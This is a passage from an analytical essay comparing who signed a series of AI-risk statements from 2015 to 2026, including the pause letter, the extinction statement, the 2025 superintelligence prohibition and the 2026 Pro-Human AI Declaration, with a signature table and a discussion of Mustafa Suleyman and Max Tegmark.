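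The demand is stronger than a pause, but its terms are looser. The statement doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus "broad", whereas in 2017 FLI used a specific figure, 90% of the people it had invited. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most". An AI system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

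The signatories read it differently as well. Russell said in the same release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it" and that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. FLI's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. The poll's more direct result was that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

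Futurism's *Steves Unite* raised Kate Crawford's 2016 objection that AI doesn't have to become superintelligent to do harm. Chatbots and image generators were already disrupting education and producing pornography of people who hadn't consented to it.

FLI's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, covered such harms. Its 33 principles include labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that unions, churches and campaign groups from the left and the right worked on the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The criminal liability principle has clear consequences for executives, unlike most of the Asilomar Principles.

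FLI also changed whom it invited. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Emilia Javorsky of FLI said the organisers had deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Altman and Musk out of concern about concentrated corporate power. In 2015 FLI had put Musk on its advisory board and used his money for its first research grants. A public petition for the new declaration, Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), begins by accusing "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of racing to conquer AI at all costs.

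### Who signed what

In this table, a dash means that a signature is unconfirmed, not that the person refused.

| | 2015 letter | 2017 principles | March 2023 pause | May 2023 extinction | 2025 prohibition | 2026 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind, later Microsoft | Yes | – | – | Yes | No | Yes |
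| Sam Altman, OpenAI | – | – | – | Yes | No | Left out |
| Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | Yes | – | – | No | – | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Left out |

A dash under the pause letter is stronger evidence that someone didn't sign than a dash under the 2017 principles. Reporters noticed three DeepMind researchers among the letter's signatories, and they would almost certainly have noticed the chief executive of DeepMind or OpenAI.

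All five leaders from DeepMind and OpenAI in the table signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but none is known to have signed that year's call for a pause. The two texts appeared two months apart, which is too short a time for a change in the leaders' commercial interests, or in the pace of AI, to explain the difference. This supports the view that a text lost many more company signatures by calling for an action than by naming the danger.

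This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demanding a pause, however, because the pause letter also came from a different organisation, ran to several paragraphs and accused the laboratories of recklessness. A chief executive who favoured a pause might still have refused to sign a text that called him an unelected leader in an out-of-control race. The demand was probably the bigger obstacle, because anyone running a leading laboratory who signed would have had to stop work immediately or explain why not, but nobody has tested this by offering the same people the same text with and without the demand.

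Some company founders did sign the pause letter. Musk and Mostaque were the best known, and neither had a rival to GPT-4 on the market. The proposed pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company within four months, and a pause by the leaders would have made it easier to catch up with them. He may have been sincere, but the pause would have required much less of him than of Altman.

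Commercial interest is therefore hard to treat as a rival explanation, since the leading companies had so much money to lose from a pause. But the 2023 statement shows that the companies' growing commercial interests had not stopped their leaders from warning the public. They had far more money at stake than in 2015, yet they signed a much more frightening text.

Naming the danger probably put off some potential signatories too. LeCun signed the 2015 letter, which mentioned only "pitfalls", but he did not sign the extinction statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* counted two of the three "Godfathers of AI" among its signatories, and LeCun is the third. Meta, where he then worked, was the main company whose leaders did not sign. The 2015 wording had kept LeCun and Yudkowsky on one list, and the word "extinction" probably made that impossible.

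The differences between 2015 and 2025 are much harder to explain. Over those ten years AI became far more capable, companies invested enormous sums in it, and FLI went from asking for research to asking for a prohibition. Faster progress may explain why Bengio and Hinton were willing to sign stronger texts. But progress also made the leading companies' products more valuable, so a prohibition would cost them more. The list of signatures can't show how much each change mattered.

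The 2026 declaration reveals even less about Altman and Musk, because the organisers didn't want them to sign. CAIS's recent campaign is similarly hard to interpret. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which will send its signatures to lawmakers through CAIS, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and presents online video creators as its leaders. CAIS had put company chiefs near the top of its list when it asked for no particular action. The change may be because the chiefs wouldn't sign a call for a slowdown, or because CAIS now cares more about reaching voters.

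### The man who signed the prohibition second time round

Suleyman doesn't fit the pattern. Futurism pointed out that he is missing from the 2025 statement, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats that statement's prohibition, lists him as a signatory. He also runs a team that is trying to build superintelligence.

Microsoft announced that team two weeks after FLI released the 2025 statement. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Suleyman rejected the idea of a race and expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. That December, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised not to continue developing a system that might "run away from us" and called this a fairly novel position in the industry.

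Suleyman's promise resembles FLI's demand, since both allow superintelligence once it is safe. But under the promise, Microsoft decides whether its own system is safe, while under the statement it has to wait for scientists and the public. That would give a company leader good reason to make the promise and not sign the statement, though Suleyman may have had a different reason.

By September 2026 he was saying it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were (Herrera, *Microsoft AI chief*, 2026). Around the end of November he told Axios that "if we can’t align it we should not build it" (quoted in The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

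His signature on the declaration shows that an executive can endorse a prohibition that would bind his own company. The declaration may also have been easier to sign than the 2025 statement. It contains 33 principles, and a signer can be thinking mostly of the 32 besides the prohibition. Microsoft's team was also starting well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What organisers and companies have said since

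Tegmark told The Guardian that he hadn't expected the pause letter to stop anyone, because competition was so intense. He said many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". This account is second-hand, and the leaders may have been telling a campaigner what he wanted to hear. It does fit their public support for a warning about extinction, which they could sign without waiting for competitors.

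Other people in the industry gave reasons for continuing. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), OpenAI's Srinivas Narayanan said of predictions of doom, "I just don't know", and described the company's strategy of releasing products gradually and learning from each stage. On that view, stopping may also keep a company from learning what goes wrong. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that FLI's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House argued that its efforts would slow innovation and help China.

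Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, suggested a less flattering reason why it was so easy to name the danger. He argued that the belief that AI will either destroy humanity or save it is "a self-serving view", because it puts its holders' work at the centre of the universe. An investor who hears that a product might end civilisation may conclude that it is very powerful. But this can't explain why Bengio and Russell signed the warning, since they also signed the demands to stop.

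Tegmark considered the pause letter a success anyway. He credited it with making alarm about AI "socially acceptable", after years in which people had kept quiet for fear of looking like "scare-mongering luddites". He also pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a British summit on AI safety. If Tegmark was right in 2023, the milder texts had made the subject respectable among researchers but not among politicians. They may still have helped, since Bengio and Russell were useful signatories in 2023 partly because they had been involved for years.

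Speaking to The Guardian, Tegmark also warned against calling godlike AI a "long-term threat", since some researchers expected it within a few years. At Asilomar, FLI had put the subject under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Tegmark now wanted companies to stop until they could meet agreed safety standards, and thought agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause".

In November 2026 Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, signed a statement against a single company, Anthropic. The statement calls on people to "curb Anthropic’s political influence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about AI that improves itself while boasting to investors about building it. Aguirre, who in 2017 hoped people would interpret "beneficial"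 in many ways, said Anthropic's safety commitments were "not worth the blogs they are posted on" and called for binding laws.

FLI still appealed to consensus, as it had in the 2015 letter. Its article begins "Experts agree" that pursuing such AI will rapidly create systems people can't control, and Aguirre attributed the claim to "most experts", but neither cites a survey.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" on its home page. In its description for search engines, it still calls itself "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles".
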